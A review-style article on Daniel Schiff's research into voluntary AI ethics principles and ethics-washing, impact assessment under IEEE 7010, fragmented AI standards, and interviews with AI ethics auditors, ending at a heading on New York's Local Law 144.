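# Daniel Schiff on AI governance beyond voluntary principles

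## What did Schiff find in voluntary AI principles, and does he call them ethics-washing?

Voluntary AI principles are published statements in which a company, government or other organisation sets out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. No law obliges the organisation to follow them. Google's list, for example, includes "Be socially beneficial". From 2016 onwards, ministries, technology companies, professional associations and campaign groups published such documents in quick succession. Most governments had not yet passed any law on AI, so for some years these statements made up much of what people meant by AI governance. Critics soon suspected ethics-washing, which means using talk of ethics to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without changing conduct.

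Daniel S. Schiff, a technology policy scholar at Purdue University in Indiana, has studied these documents, and what became of them inside organisations, since he was a doctoral student. He studied philosophy at Princeton, where he wrote an undergraduate thesis titled *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, then took a master's degree in social policy at the University of Pennsylvania and a doctorate in public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He also has some practical experience in the field, having served as secretary of IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard from the engineers' association IEEE on assessing how AI affects human well-being. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists him as responsible AI lead at the bank JP Morgan Chase in 2022 and 2023, while on leave from Purdue, where he co-directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab. Purdue University's *Faculty promotions and tenure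 approved by trustees* (2026) lists his promotion to associate professor of political science, effective 17 August 2026.

Schiff and his co-authors say that some voluntary AI principles may be ethics-washing, but they decline to say which and do not apply the label to all of them. They argue that the usual practice of judging principles as either sincere or cynical is too crude. They reached this view after reading many of the documents, though some of their findings don't fit it well.

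### Who wrote the principles, and what is in them

*What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) is a progress report by Schiff, two philosophers and a librarian who specialises in codes of ethics. They had examined 88 documents published between 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote 50 of them, companies 20 and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 18. The government documents came mainly from rich countries and a few large emerging economies, and the corporate ones from multinationals such as Microsoft, Google, IBM, Baidu and Tencent.

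The team's worry about this line-up was partly about power. Some of these companies recommended self-governance, in which firms or industries set and police their own rules, and cautioned against government regulation they considered premature. Schiff and colleagues thought this advice could narrow the range of policies under discussion, for instance on antitrust and privacy.

The full results came a year later in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), which started from 224 candidate documents and kept 112, from 25 countries. Earlier surveys had mostly looked for agreement and reduced the documents to between five and ten shared principles. The new study used 25 topics so that differences could show. Two people read each document and scored every topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was treated substantively.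 They also scored how open the drafting had been and how closely each document dealt with law. Naming the EU's data protection regulation earned a 1, for example, while working out how a particular law applies to an AI problem earned a 2. Schiff was one of the two readers for all 112 documents, which kept the scoring consistent and also means that his judgement influenced the scores throughout.

| | Public sector | Companies | NGOs |
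|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 26 | 32 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 (average) | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Depth of treatment, 0 to 2 (average) | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| At least partly open drafting | about three-quarters | about one-quarter | similar to public sector |
| Detailed engagement with law | more than half | about one in five | about one in three |
| Length in pages (average) | 39 | 14 | 46 |

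Companies score lowest on every row, but some rows deserve less weight than others. The depth score counts a missing topic as zero. When Schiff and colleagues left the missing topics out, all three sectors scored between 1.5 and 1.63, so companies covered fewer topics but in about the same depth. The corporate documents were also much shorter, which the team acknowledges could account for some of the differences. Length is a weaker explanation for closed drafting, since a company can consult widely about a one-page code. However, the team relied on each document's own account of how it was drafted, and a short document has less room for one.

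Five topics were prominent in every sector: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Beyond those, the sectors differed. Governments wrote about unemployment and economic growth, and NGOs gave more space than companies did to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies favoured problems such as bias and transparency, which a firm can promise to fix by engineering. The team criticises this emphasis for directing scrutiny to a product's design and away from the business decisions behind it.

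Schiff and colleagues offer two explanations for the thin treatment of law, and the scores fit both. It could show a lack of seriousness of the kind critics call ethics-washing, with companies promoting self-governance to avoid public oversight. Or it could reflect a division of labour, in which governments write to prepare future regulation while companies write to reassure customers and comply with existing laws.

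The documents overwhelmingly lacked any discussion of monitoring or evaluation, a more telling result that does not appear in the study's tables. The team had considered recording whether each document proposed either, and whether the monitors would come from inside or outside the organisation, but dropped the idea because there was so little to record. They remarked that this absence, which held across all three sectors, may itself be a finding. A government strategy with no plan for checking results differs from a company's promise with no plan for checking compliance, but both leave readers little means of holding the organisation to what it wrote.

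The study also found that public bodies put growth and national competitiveness first, usually more openly than companies did, and often treated ethical problems as side issues or even as obstacles to innovation. Schiff and colleagues concluded that critics should examine the economic logic behind AI policy as a whole rather than corporate motives alone. That is a fair reading of their data, though it does not make the corporate documents any better.

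These figures cover a first wave of documents. The team stopped collecting in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and included only those available in English.

### Six motives and five signs

An organisation's reasons for publishing are much harder to establish than what it published, which is a matter of record. In the 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues proposed six motives, arranged in three pairs. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) later labelled the pairs goals, strategies and signals.

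The goals are social responsibility and competitive advantage. The team cites *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 294-page IEEE document with many outside contributors, as a likely example of social responsibility. (Schiff has worked on an IEEE standard, which gives him some reason to think well of the organisation.) They cite national strategies such as Malta's and Mexico's, which openly discuss getting ahead of other countries, as examples of competitive advantage. A government or firm can pursue both goals, and the team notes that economic growth can itself be a public good.

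The strategies differ in whom the document is meant to influence. Internal planning means using it to change one's own organisation, as when a company writes principles to guide its laboratories. External intervention means using it to change the surroundings, including the law. The 2020 paper says companies may adopt voluntary codes to pre-empt regulation and so escape stricter rules, and this example of external intervention matters most for the ethics-washing debate. The paper cites *The Future Computed*, a short book that Microsoft published in 2018, which argues for patience because good regulation requires time for everyone to work out the key principles. The 2022 chapter adds Microsoft's estimate that this would take more than a couple of years and almost certainly under two decades.

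An organisation may want to signal that it is responsible or a leader in AI, whether or not either is true. In its strategy, for example, Mexico celebrated joining an "elite club" of countries with AI plans. Signalling responsibility can be innocent, as when a company that has made real sacrifices wants credit for them. It can also cover for inaction or harm, which is how Schiff and colleagues classify ethics-washing. They add that they do not attribute this motive to any particular organisation.

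The pairs are independent of one another, which makes the typology useful but also limits it. For example, a firm that publishes principles in the hope of delaying a law might want higher profits, or it might sincerely believe that a hasty law would do damage, and it could publish the same words in either case. The typology helps a reader list the possibilities but offers no way to choose among them.

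In their 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues suggest five observable features that might mark a document as more likely to achieve its purposes. They describe two of these, engagement with law and provision for enforcement, as signs of seriousness.

- Engagement with law and governance: the authors discuss specific laws and policies, where others merely affirm that one should obey the law.
- Specificity: a British parliamentary report recommended that a named public body investigate a named model for sharing personal data securely. Intel's recommendation that "robust" privacy frameworks should also apply to AI gave nobody a task.
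- Reach: many people read, cite or sign the document.
- Enforceability and monitoring: the organisation says how somebody will check compliance and what follows from a breach.
- Iteration and follow-up: the authors plan revisions, pilot tests or further consultation.

Enforceability has the strongest argument behind it. An insincere organisation can state its values as easily as a sincere one, but independent outside scrutiny is burdensome, especially for an organisation with something to hide. The team therefore reasons that an organisation that accepts such scrutiny is less likely to be engaged in pure signalling.

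Reach looks much weaker, since successful ethics-washing would also have wide reach. In a revised list in their 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues replace reach with public participation.

The team presents these as hypotheses. Nobody in these papers followed documents over time to see whether those with more of the five features changed behaviour more. The team also notes that "success" is ambiguous, because a document meant to polish a brand succeeds if the brand gains, even when nothing changes inside the company. Still, the list can be roughly applied to the 2021 results. Companies scored worst on law, and monitoring, the feature with the most support, was almost absent.

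### The charge of ethics-washing

The critics made more than one accusation. One was that companies use ethics where law should apply, and decide for themselves what the ethics require. Wagner (2018) makes this charge in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* reproduces one of Wagner's examples. On a conference panel in 2018, a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI company, repeatedly stressed how ethically the firm behaved. The same speaker blamed the British government for a data scandal in which the health records of 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis.

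In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark argue that high-profile statements of AI values "co-opt the language of some critics" and fold it into a narrow view in which technology advances on a fixed course and experts manage the consequences. As Schiff and his co-authors summarise the argument, companies shift responsibility onto designers to avoid close scrutiny of business decisions. The 2021 finding about fixable problems gives this argument some support.

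Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed 21 sets of guidelines, was blunter. Schiff and colleagues quote him as writing that ethical considerations in AI "are mainly used for public relations purposes". They point out that his source, a book by Paula Boddington, had written only of "a danger" that codes might serve no other purpose. Hagendorff also claims that ethics codes have virtually no effect on practice, citing an experiment in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of work scenarios. Some participants had received the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. Their decisions showed no statistically significant difference from those of the other participants in any of 11 ethical scenarios. Schiff and his co-authors reply that this does not prove codes worthless.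 They are right, since handing someone a code is a weak test of what it could do if backed by training and penalties. But most of the documents in their own collection had no such backing either, so the experiment may resemble the real situation more closely than their reply suggests.

Bietti (2020) raised a different kind of objection in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. Bietti agreed that companies had used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-governance, but also faulted the backlash for what Bietti called "ethics bashing". Critics had equated ethics with advisory boards and self-governance schemes, and so dismissed moral philosophy along with them. Someone who thinks a company's ethics board is a sham may still need ethical argument to explain what is wrong with it.

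### Schiff's charitable reading

Schiff's most direct answer to the critics is in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines the principles-to-practices gap, the failure of stated principles to become routine decisions and procedures inside organisations. It offers five explanations for the gap, none of which is bad faith. Schiff and his co-authors accept that Greene's and Hagendorff's criticisms may be true in part, or of some organisations, but they think a "multifaceted and charitable interpretation" is appropriate and likely to help bring about change.

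They consider it appropriate because a company is made up of coalitions that cooperate and compete, and the individuals in them may themselves have conflicting roles and preferences. If an ethics researcher drafts principles in earnest, a lobbyist backs them because a bill is pending, and the marketing department backs them because customers will like them, there is no single answer to what "the company" meant by publishing them. Schiff has also pursued this picture of organisations outside AI ethics, publishing a method with S. C. Ganz in 2025 for modelling conflict inside them.

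Some evidence supports him. Schiff and colleagues mention petitions, walkouts and resignations by technology workers, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in a firm shares one cynical motive. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found considerable variation between firms in how they use ethics. This variation is evidence against any single verdict on all companies, including Hagendorff's, but it is equally compatible with the critics being right about some of them.

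The claim that charity will be beneficial is a tactical reason for it. Someone who hopes to persuade companies to adopt better procedures may do well not to begin by calling them liars, but this has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.

The larger difficulty is that Schiff's teams have no more access to motives than their opponents do. In the 2020 survey, Schiff and colleagues say they lack a systematic method for inferring motives, and the 2022 chapter calls the task "notoriously difficult". If documents cannot reveal whether their issuers acted in good or bad faith, they support agnosticism rather than the charitable reading. The team's own data also gave some reason for suspicion. Companies gave social responsibility and trust a high place relative to other topics but scored lowest on breadth, depth and law, and Schiff and colleagues wrote that a signalling strategy "that in part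 substitutes for genuine concern" may explain the pattern. This is the closest Schiff comes to alleging ethics-washing himself, but the remark is hedged, is about the sector and names no firm. The 2022 chapter does discuss Google, whose AI ethics board allegedly had no real veto and collapsed soon after public criticism of its membership, but it attributes the accusation to others.

Even if Schiff is right that motives are mixed nearly everywhere, conduct may not change. In a firm made of coalitions, the outcome depends on which of them controls budgets and product launches, and sincere people who control neither can write excellent principles that have no effect. Sincerity does not answer Wagner's objection either. If legislators hold off because an industry seems to be handling its own ethics, the public goes without a law even if the principles were written sincerely. The charitable reading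 works best against the accusation of hypocrisy, which is the hardest part of the ethics-washing charge to prove and possibly the least important.

Outsiders can hope to examine conduct, but not motive. To do so, Schiff and colleagues propose at the end of the 2021 study interviewing the people who wrote the documents and using impact assessments of actual AI systems to find out whether anyone is putting the principles into practice.

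## Why does Schiff think principles fail in practice, and what would impact assessments and standards add?

Schiff and his co-authors attribute the gap between principles and practice mostly to how organisations divide work and knowledge. A company can publish principles it means to keep and still employ nobody who both knows what they require of a given product and has the authority to act on that knowledge. To close the gap, Schiff and his co-authors propose impact assessments, a repeated process of identifying and measuring how an AI system affects people and their surroundings. They make a good case that this would reveal effects companies now miss. They are vaguer about what a company should do about those effects, and they offer no evidence from real use that impact assessments work.

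### Five explanations, then six

Schiff and colleagues began their 2020 list with the complexity of AI's impacts. They cite fieldwork showing that engineers tend to think about a single product and the physical harm it might do. Research on responsible AI covers a little more, mostly bias and transparency. But many harms come from the combined effects of many systems on people over time. They argue that algorithms that steer people towards entertaining videos have also led to filter bubbles, which may feed polarisation and misinformation. Checking one recommendation model for bias would not reveal this.

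The "many hands" problem arises when so many people share responsibility that nobody fully holds it. For example, an engineer working on a facial recognition system for the police can reduce the difference in error rates between racial groups and consider the job done. Whether the police should use the system at all matters just as much, but the engineer may leave that question to executives or lawyers, while managers focus on revenue. The company may even bring in an ethicist for such questions but give them no real say.

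The disciplinary divide makes it hard for engineers and social scientists to help one another. An engineer who wants a fair system must pick a mathematical measure of fairness, and the measures trade off against each other. A system that advises judges on sentencing can do well on the chosen measure and still go wrong in court, because its training data came from another region or because the judge trusts it too much. Social scientists are more likely to foresee these problems, but their advice can be too vague to use or beyond an engineer's power to carry out, such as changing the structure of capitalism.

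There are also too many tools. In a 2019 review, Jessica Morley and colleagues found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. Many lacked usable instructions, and few had been tested enough to show where they worked. The amount of guidance has since grown. Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, condensed more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports. A practice is narrower than a tool, so the two counts don't give a growth rate, but few companies have the staff to read either list.

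The last explanation in the 2020 paper is that technical and non-technical staff work separately. An ethics board that meets engineers only occasionally may ban a system that the engineers could have fixed, or approve one whose risks it does not understand. The engineers never hear how their colleagues weigh profit against social harm.

All five explanations are plausible, but Schiff and colleagues drew them from other people's research and did not measure how much each contributes in real companies. They also say that the explanations may overlap and that there may be others. *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Schiff, Rakova and Ayesh, 2021), a journal version by the same five authors, treats the separation of staff as part of the many hands problem and adds two new explanations.

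One problem is the governance of knowledge. An organisation has to create knowledge about ethical risks, store it, pass it to the right people and apply it. Software teams have routine ways to flag a bug or an unfinished feature. If they have no way to flag an ethical worry, only the person who noticed it may ever know about it.

The other addition, which they put first, is incentives. The 2020 list had left out motives, but they now allowed that a firm might use principles for ethics-washing. They also described a less sinister possibility, in which a firm puts profit and legal risk first and so never builds the procedures or culture it would need to weigh anything else. They kept their charitable reading of companies, but wrote that the tension between economic and social motives "should be taken seriously". This improves on the first version because the other explanations describe problems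 that a determined company could fix, and incentives help explain why a company might lack that determination.

### What a remedy would need

Schiff and colleagues wanted one overarching framework to help a company choose among narrower tools. They set six criteria for it:

- Broad: it covers many kinds of social and economic effect.
- Operationalizable: people can turn a principle into specific decisions, each with someone accountable for it.
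- Flexible: it suits different systems, uses and organisations.
- Iterative: the organisation repeats it as the system or its surroundings change.
- Guided: a person of moderate skill can follow the instructions, and there is public evidence that the method works.
- Participatory: people from several disciplines contribute, as do members of the public whom the system may affect.

In 2020 they presented impact assessment as a promising way to meet these criteria. By 2021 they claimed only that it could meet "many of" them. Under their strict definition, an impact assessment must measure effects as well as predict them. Listing likely harms and adopting good practices to avoid them does not qualify, even if a developer calls it an impact assessment.

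Their model is IEEE 7010, the well-being standard that Schiff helped develop. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues detail the procedure in *IEEE 7010*, their 2020 introduction to the standard.

The assessment starts with internal analysis. The organisation writes down what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it might affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. Staff then test these guesses through interviews or focus groups with users and other people the system affects. For a product used in schools, that would mean talking to pupils, teachers, parents and administrators. Staff may then revise the internal analysis based on what they hear.

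Next the organisation chooses indicators, measurable signs of some aspect of well-being. If people worry about the environment, the indicator could be the level of air pollution. IEEE 7010 provides sample indicators, mostly from established research on well-being, and groups them into domains. Both 2020 papers give the number of domains as twelve but list the same eleven: affect (roughly, mood and emotion), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological well-being, and work. The organisation records where each indicator came from, why it was chosen and any changes made to it.

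Next, the organisation takes baseline readings, then further readings once people have begun using the system. It also collects data on a statistically similar population, because the readings could easily be misinterpreted without a comparison. If commuters report less stress after a company launches a self-driving car, but similar commuters who never ride in one report the same improvement, the car probably contributed little. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tie a change in well-being to one product, and ask organisations for good-faith efforts that improve with practice. Finally, the organisation uses the results to alter the system and repeats the process.

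### More than carbon

The main worked example is a hypothetical company that has built an AI system to decide where to plant trees. The system uses satellite and drone images, and the goal is to store as much carbon as possible.

Suppose the system ranks one stretch of land highest because trees there would absorb the most carbon. People may hunt or gather plants on that land, and an endangered species may live there, but a count of carbon includes neither fact. The omission can also undermine the company's own purpose, since people who lose by the planting may delay or resist it, and the forest may then store less carbon in the long run than the system predicted.

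An assessment should catch this early. In the internal analysis, the company would identify possible effects on species diversity, the local economy and native groups. It would then consult the native groups, along with conservationists, landowners, scientists, local businesses and officials. Next, it would add to its original indicator others such as forest area as a share of all land. Once it had the data, it could write new constraints or targets into the model. Where a formula would be too crude, it could take the model's suggestions to a board of representatives, who would judge them against what they know of the wildlife and how people use the land.

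The example is persuasive except for its indicators. Schiff and colleagues suggest three from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals: the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases, economic losses from disasters relative to global GDP, and the share of cities that give civil society a direct part in urban planning. None of them measures the number of species or how native groups say they are faring, although both concerns came up in the company's own analysis. Nor could one firm's tree planting visibly change disaster losses as a share of the world economy. Schiff and colleagues do say that the indicators are only illustrations and need not come from the UN's list, and IEEE 7010 allows organisations to adapt national measures to a smaller scale. Still, if people who helped to write the standard have trouble choosing indicators, an ordinary product team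 will need a lot of help.

Even with better indicators, the company might know exactly how many species a plantation would displace and still not know how much carbon would justify displacing them.

### The missing guidance

Schiff and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2020, calling guidance "the most challenging issue currently" because a given harm doesn't imply a specific fix and a complete list of fixes is probably impossible. The difficulty comes from two of their own criteria, breadth and flexibility. A method that covers all of well-being and suits any system can't give anyone very exact instructions. They proposed writing separate guidance for each sector, type of system and use. IEEE has since run a follow-on project on applying the standard to companies' environmental, social and governance targets, but this too refers users to recognised indicators without setting any metrics.

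The 2020 introduction to IEEE 7010, which appeared in the same year as the standard, acknowledged that there were no case studies of its use yet, and the 2021 article added none. Gupta (2021), in a summary of *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, welcomed the practical focus and said that the next step was to test the ideas empirically. By the authors' definition, a guided framework comes with public evidence that it works, so on the evidence they gave, IEEE 7010 did not yet meet that criterion.

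They helped write the standard, which is another reason to want evidence from other people. They disclosed their role in all three papers, and in the first they also named assessments by the Canadian government and the AI Now Institute as promising alternatives.

Impact assessment also addresses some of these problems better than others. Measuring many effects directly addresses the complexity of AI's impacts, and consultation brings in people whom engineers would not otherwise meet. But an assessment cannot by itself put engineers and ethicists on the same team. Schiff and colleagues therefore recommend reorganising companies so that, say, a philosopher or an ethnographer works on a system alongside its developers. They also want universities to teach impact assessment, and cite a review of about 200 courses on AI, machine learning and data science in which little more than one in ten mentioned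 ethics in the syllabus or description. IEEE 7010 adds to the excess of tools and does not change a company's incentives.

### Hundreds of standards

Schiff returned to these problems in a handbook chapter he wrote alone, *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026). He analysed 517 entries, some of them successive versions of the same document, from the Alan Turing Institute's database of AI standards. He also reprinted a well-known cartoon in which an attempt to replace 14 competing standards produces a fifteenth.

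Schiff is less enthusiastic about IEEE 7010 in the chapter than in the earlier papers. He distinguishes outcome standards, which set a result that a system must achieve, from process standards, which set out steps for an organisation to follow. He classes IEEE 7010 as a process standard and warns that such standards are often poorly defined, hard to measure and easy to weaken. But a system can also meet an outcome standard, such as a numerical fairness test, while the wider injustice continues. He suggests using numbers where they make sense, as with carbon emissions, and a structured process where people dispute what the goal means, as with environmental justice; the tree-planting company would need both kinds of standard.

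Standards can also reproduce the divisions they are meant to remove. Schiff describes a company in which risk managers follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, while ethics staff prefer IEEE 7010 and data scientists run narrow tests for bias. Each group can claim to be following a standard, but the company still has no common approach. IEEE has started more than a dozen overlapping projects in the series that includes 7010 and provides no tool for choosing among them. The documents refer readers to other standards, which refer them to still more.

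Schiff wants standards bodies to share drafts, publish tables showing where their requirements match, and recognise one another's certificates, rather than agree on a single global standard. He thinks companies should settle for a combination of standards and tools that is good enough. They might begin with a general framework such as NIST's, add IEEE 7010 if well-being is a particular concern, and then adopt everyday tools such as model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and where it fails. Because AI changes faster than committees can approve standards, he suggests interim updates every six or twelve months. He also wants standards bodies to pay for members of the public to take part.

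This is sensible advice for a small firm that would otherwise do nothing. It could also become an excuse for doing very little, a risk Schiff acknowledges but does not consider especially serious. Harmonising weak standards also would not make them stronger.

Schiff's most useful recommendation is that anyone who issues a standard should also be responsible for a how-to guide, with case studies and sample code, and should plan for pilot tests. Such guidance was missing in 2020. He thinks there may already be enough frameworks, and that nobody has evaluated the overwhelming majority of them. If so, studying how IEEE 7010 works in a few companies would be more useful than writing another standard like it.

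### General-purpose AI

While the tree-planting system has one job, frontier AI systems, the advanced general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, have thousands. Most risk management standards for AI predate these systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from this mismatch. Schiff is one of its 29 authors, who state that authorship does not imply agreement with everything in the report, so no single point in it can be taken as his own view.

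Ziosi and colleagues go through five stages of risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation), list the unresolved problems at each, and name who should work on them, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. They deliberately propose no specific solutions. They sort the problems into three kinds: those on which scientists do not yet agree, those where the habits of AI companies clash with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but organisations fail to do it. The third kind is much the same as the principles-to-practices gap. They note, for instance, that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, although looking beyond intended uses is a basic part of planning for risk.

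General-purpose AI makes the opening questions of IEEE 7010 much harder to answer. A developer can say what a tree-planting system is for and roughly whom it will affect, but with a general model, both depend on what each user asks and which other software the model can control. The report offers limited help with this part of Schiff's proposal because it leaves out consultation and monitoring to keep its scope manageable, and a well-being assessment relies on both.

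### Still voluntary

IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, which is less strict than a full IEEE standard. Schiff and colleagues describe it as a voluntary industry standard and as part of private-sector self-governance. It goes beyond principles by giving companies a procedure, but each company still decides whether to begin, whom to consult, which indicators to use and what to change afterwards.

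In his later chapter, Schiff accepts that this freedom invites ethics-washing, since a company can pick the easiest standard, or the easiest parts of one, and advertise that it complies. Sincere companies can fail too. In his example, an ethics team wants a panel of ordinary citizens to advise on a product, but the risk team can't settle how to recruit and pay them or how to protect trade secrets, and the product team has never run such a panel. Without outside pressure to solve these problems, the company may never convene it.

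A voluntary standard can gain some force if governments favour companies that follow it when awarding contracts, courts take it into account, or legislators write it into law. Otherwise, the company controls the evidence about itself. IEEE 7010 allows a company to publish its results but does not require it to, so a company could complete every step, find that its system was making people worse off, and not disclose the finding.

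## Can audits hold companies to their principles?

An audit could take some of that control away from the company. In an AI ethics audit, someone evaluates an AI system, or an organisation's handling of AI, against stated criteria and reports the findings. The criteria may come from a law, a standard or the company's own principles. Schiff and two co-authors interviewed AI ethics auditors and found that audits can fix particular faults but seldom let outsiders check a company's promises. The auditors hoped regulation would help. But New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, and the results suggest that requiring an audit achieves little by itself.

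### Thirty-four auditors

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez approached 100 people and interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022 for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). The interviewees worked at 23 private organisations in seven countries, most of them in the United States or Spain. Eighteen of the organisations, including start-ups, consultancies and law firms, audited other companies. At the other five, which included a retailer and an insurer, the interviewees reviewed their own employer's AI.

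Schiff and colleagues call the first group external auditors and the second internal. "External" means only that the auditor works for a different organisation. The company under review is still the client and helps decide what the auditor looks at.

The interviews lasted about 45 minutes each. The team did not interview clients separately or speak to members of the public, so both the success stories and the complaints come from auditors.

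### How an audit runs

AI ethics audits go through the same three stages as financial ones: planning, performing and reporting.

In the planning stage, the auditor and the client decide what to examine, mainly by choosing between an algorithmic audit and a governance audit. If a bank uses an AI model to approve loans, an algorithmic auditor would examine the model's data and compare its results for different groups of applicants. A governance auditor would examine how the bank oversees the model, including who approved it, what records the bank keeps and who would notice if it began to go wrong. Ten of the 23 organisations did governance audits, five did algorithmic audits, four did both, and the other four sold testing software.

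Auditors then look for risks, using questionnaires and scorecards, and test the models. They put more effort into listing risks than measuring them, and the least into reducing them. Most of their work deals with bias, privacy and explainability, which suit technical tests. At one Spanish company, staff answered 14 questions about the company's five principles for each product before launch. This was a direct attempt to hold the company to its principles, but the company wrote both the principles and the questions, and its own staff ran the check.

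Auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, and risk and legal staff. They rarely consulted the public or vulnerable groups, so most audits lacked the consultation that Schiff's impact assessments depend on.

Almost every audit produced a technical report, nearly always for readers inside the company. One external auditor suggested that a client could edit its internal report into a public version as a "sweetener for regulators", though the client would choose what that version disclosed.

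Few auditors had a definite measure of success, and some were surprised by the question. Several mentioned a less biased or more accurate model, and others mentioned a finished report. An auditor in Spain gave a better answer, saying that success starts when the client acts on the recommendations. But auditors can't always find out whether that happened. One said that several clients had stopped using the audited systems, so there was nothing to audit again.

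### Motives and budgets

Regulation was the motive that interviewees mentioned most, in 104 of their 324 remarks on the subject. Reputation came second, with 69. Interviewees mentioned the EU AI Act, then still a draft, far more than any other law. Some auditors described clients who believed in the work, or who found that a model with ethical problems was a bad model. Others doubted that companies feared the law much. One predicted that companies "will not feel the heat for several years", because they had made so little effort to comply with the EU's earlier data protection law.

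Unclear regulation was also the most common complaint. An external auditor in the United States said that companies that talked about AI ethics did not budget for it because "there's no well-defined regulation". This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion, and people who sell audits stand to gain from laws that require them.

Schiff's later work on the job market offers a partial check. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, including Schiff, 2025) analysed 4.46 million American adverts for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. The share listing ethics or governance skills rose from around 6% to around 10%. AI job adverts overall fell sharply in 2023, but those listing these skills fell less. Employers now seek more than 100,000 people with such skills each year.

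These figures may not contradict the complaint about budgets, because the team counted generously. Its search terms included "privacy", "compliance" and "risk management", so a data scientist who spends an hour a week on privacy rules could count as an ethics or governance professional. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people would spend only part of their time on the subject. Their contract with Lightcast, which supplied the data, also prevented them from publishing the full list of terms. Lightcast's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* used a much narrower test and drew the opposite conclusion. It looked for adverts that combined "AI" with words such as "ethical" or "responsible". Under either count, an advert does not show whether the new employee will have a budget or any power to stop a product.

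The adverts also don't establish whether companies are responding to regulation. Demand was highest in finance and insurance, which are heavily regulated, and this fits the auditors' explanation. But Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that AI adverts mention responsible AI relatively often in the Netherlands and Switzerland and rarely in Spain and Poland. The EU AI Act covers the Netherlands, Spain and Poland alike, and Switzerland is outside the EU.

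### Too early to call it a failure?

Schiff and colleagues concede that most external audits do not yet meet the usual criteria of independence, adequate knowledge of the client's internal controls and open reporting. Many interviewees doubted that they were doing "true" auditing, because they also advised the companies they reviewed, and external auditors often hoped for more work from the same clients. Even so, the team considers it "arguably premature" to call this a failure and describes the field as "transitional and developmental".

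The interviews offer some evidence of progress. Earlier research had found that auditors referred to effectively no standards, but these interviewees named dozens of laws, standards and frameworks. Auditors had persuaded clients to keep inventories of their models, and one said that removing 20 features from a client's model had greatly reduced the disparity between groups. These are useful improvements, and a company might not have made them without an auditor.

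But Schiff and colleagues give no date by which the transition should be over. They would count it as a failure if the field never developed enough independent auditors and relied largely on consulting. By their own account, the field was still in that state in 2022. Whether their optimism was justified depends on what happened afterwards, which their interviews can't show.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) are harsher in *AI auditing*. They count any auditor who has a contract with the company as internal, which would include most of the auditors Schiff calls external. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with examples from journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies, and looked for documented effects. They examined three consultancies closely and found the direct impact of their audits unclear. They judged that such audits primarily serve the client.

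One case is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what the audit would cover. It later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting what ORCAA had found.

Journalists had the most effect. After one investigation, officials abandoned a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities. Campaigners were also effective, often through the courts.

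The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultants. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field, while commissioned audits are often confidential, so consultants' successes may never become public. A survey of this kind would miss the auditor who removed those 20 features, for example. But the secrecy is itself a serious defect, because even if a confidential audit improves a product, the public can't use it to find out whether a company kept its word.

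Journalists have the opposite problem, since they can publish what they like but usually can't see inside the company. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want to combine access with independence. They argue that governments should require audits, and that professional auditors should carry them out following set standards and under government oversight, much as in finance. They imagine an insurer whose AI system charges more in certain parts of town. An outsider could discover the higher prices by submitting test applications. An auditor with access to the system could also find the cause, old accident data from when more young drivers lived there. At the next audit, the auditor could check whether the insurer had dealt with it.

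Lawmakers have tended to ask for less than this. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe that laws and bills on both sides of the Atlantic mostly favour audits that the companies themselves commission, pay for and control.

### New York's Local Law 144

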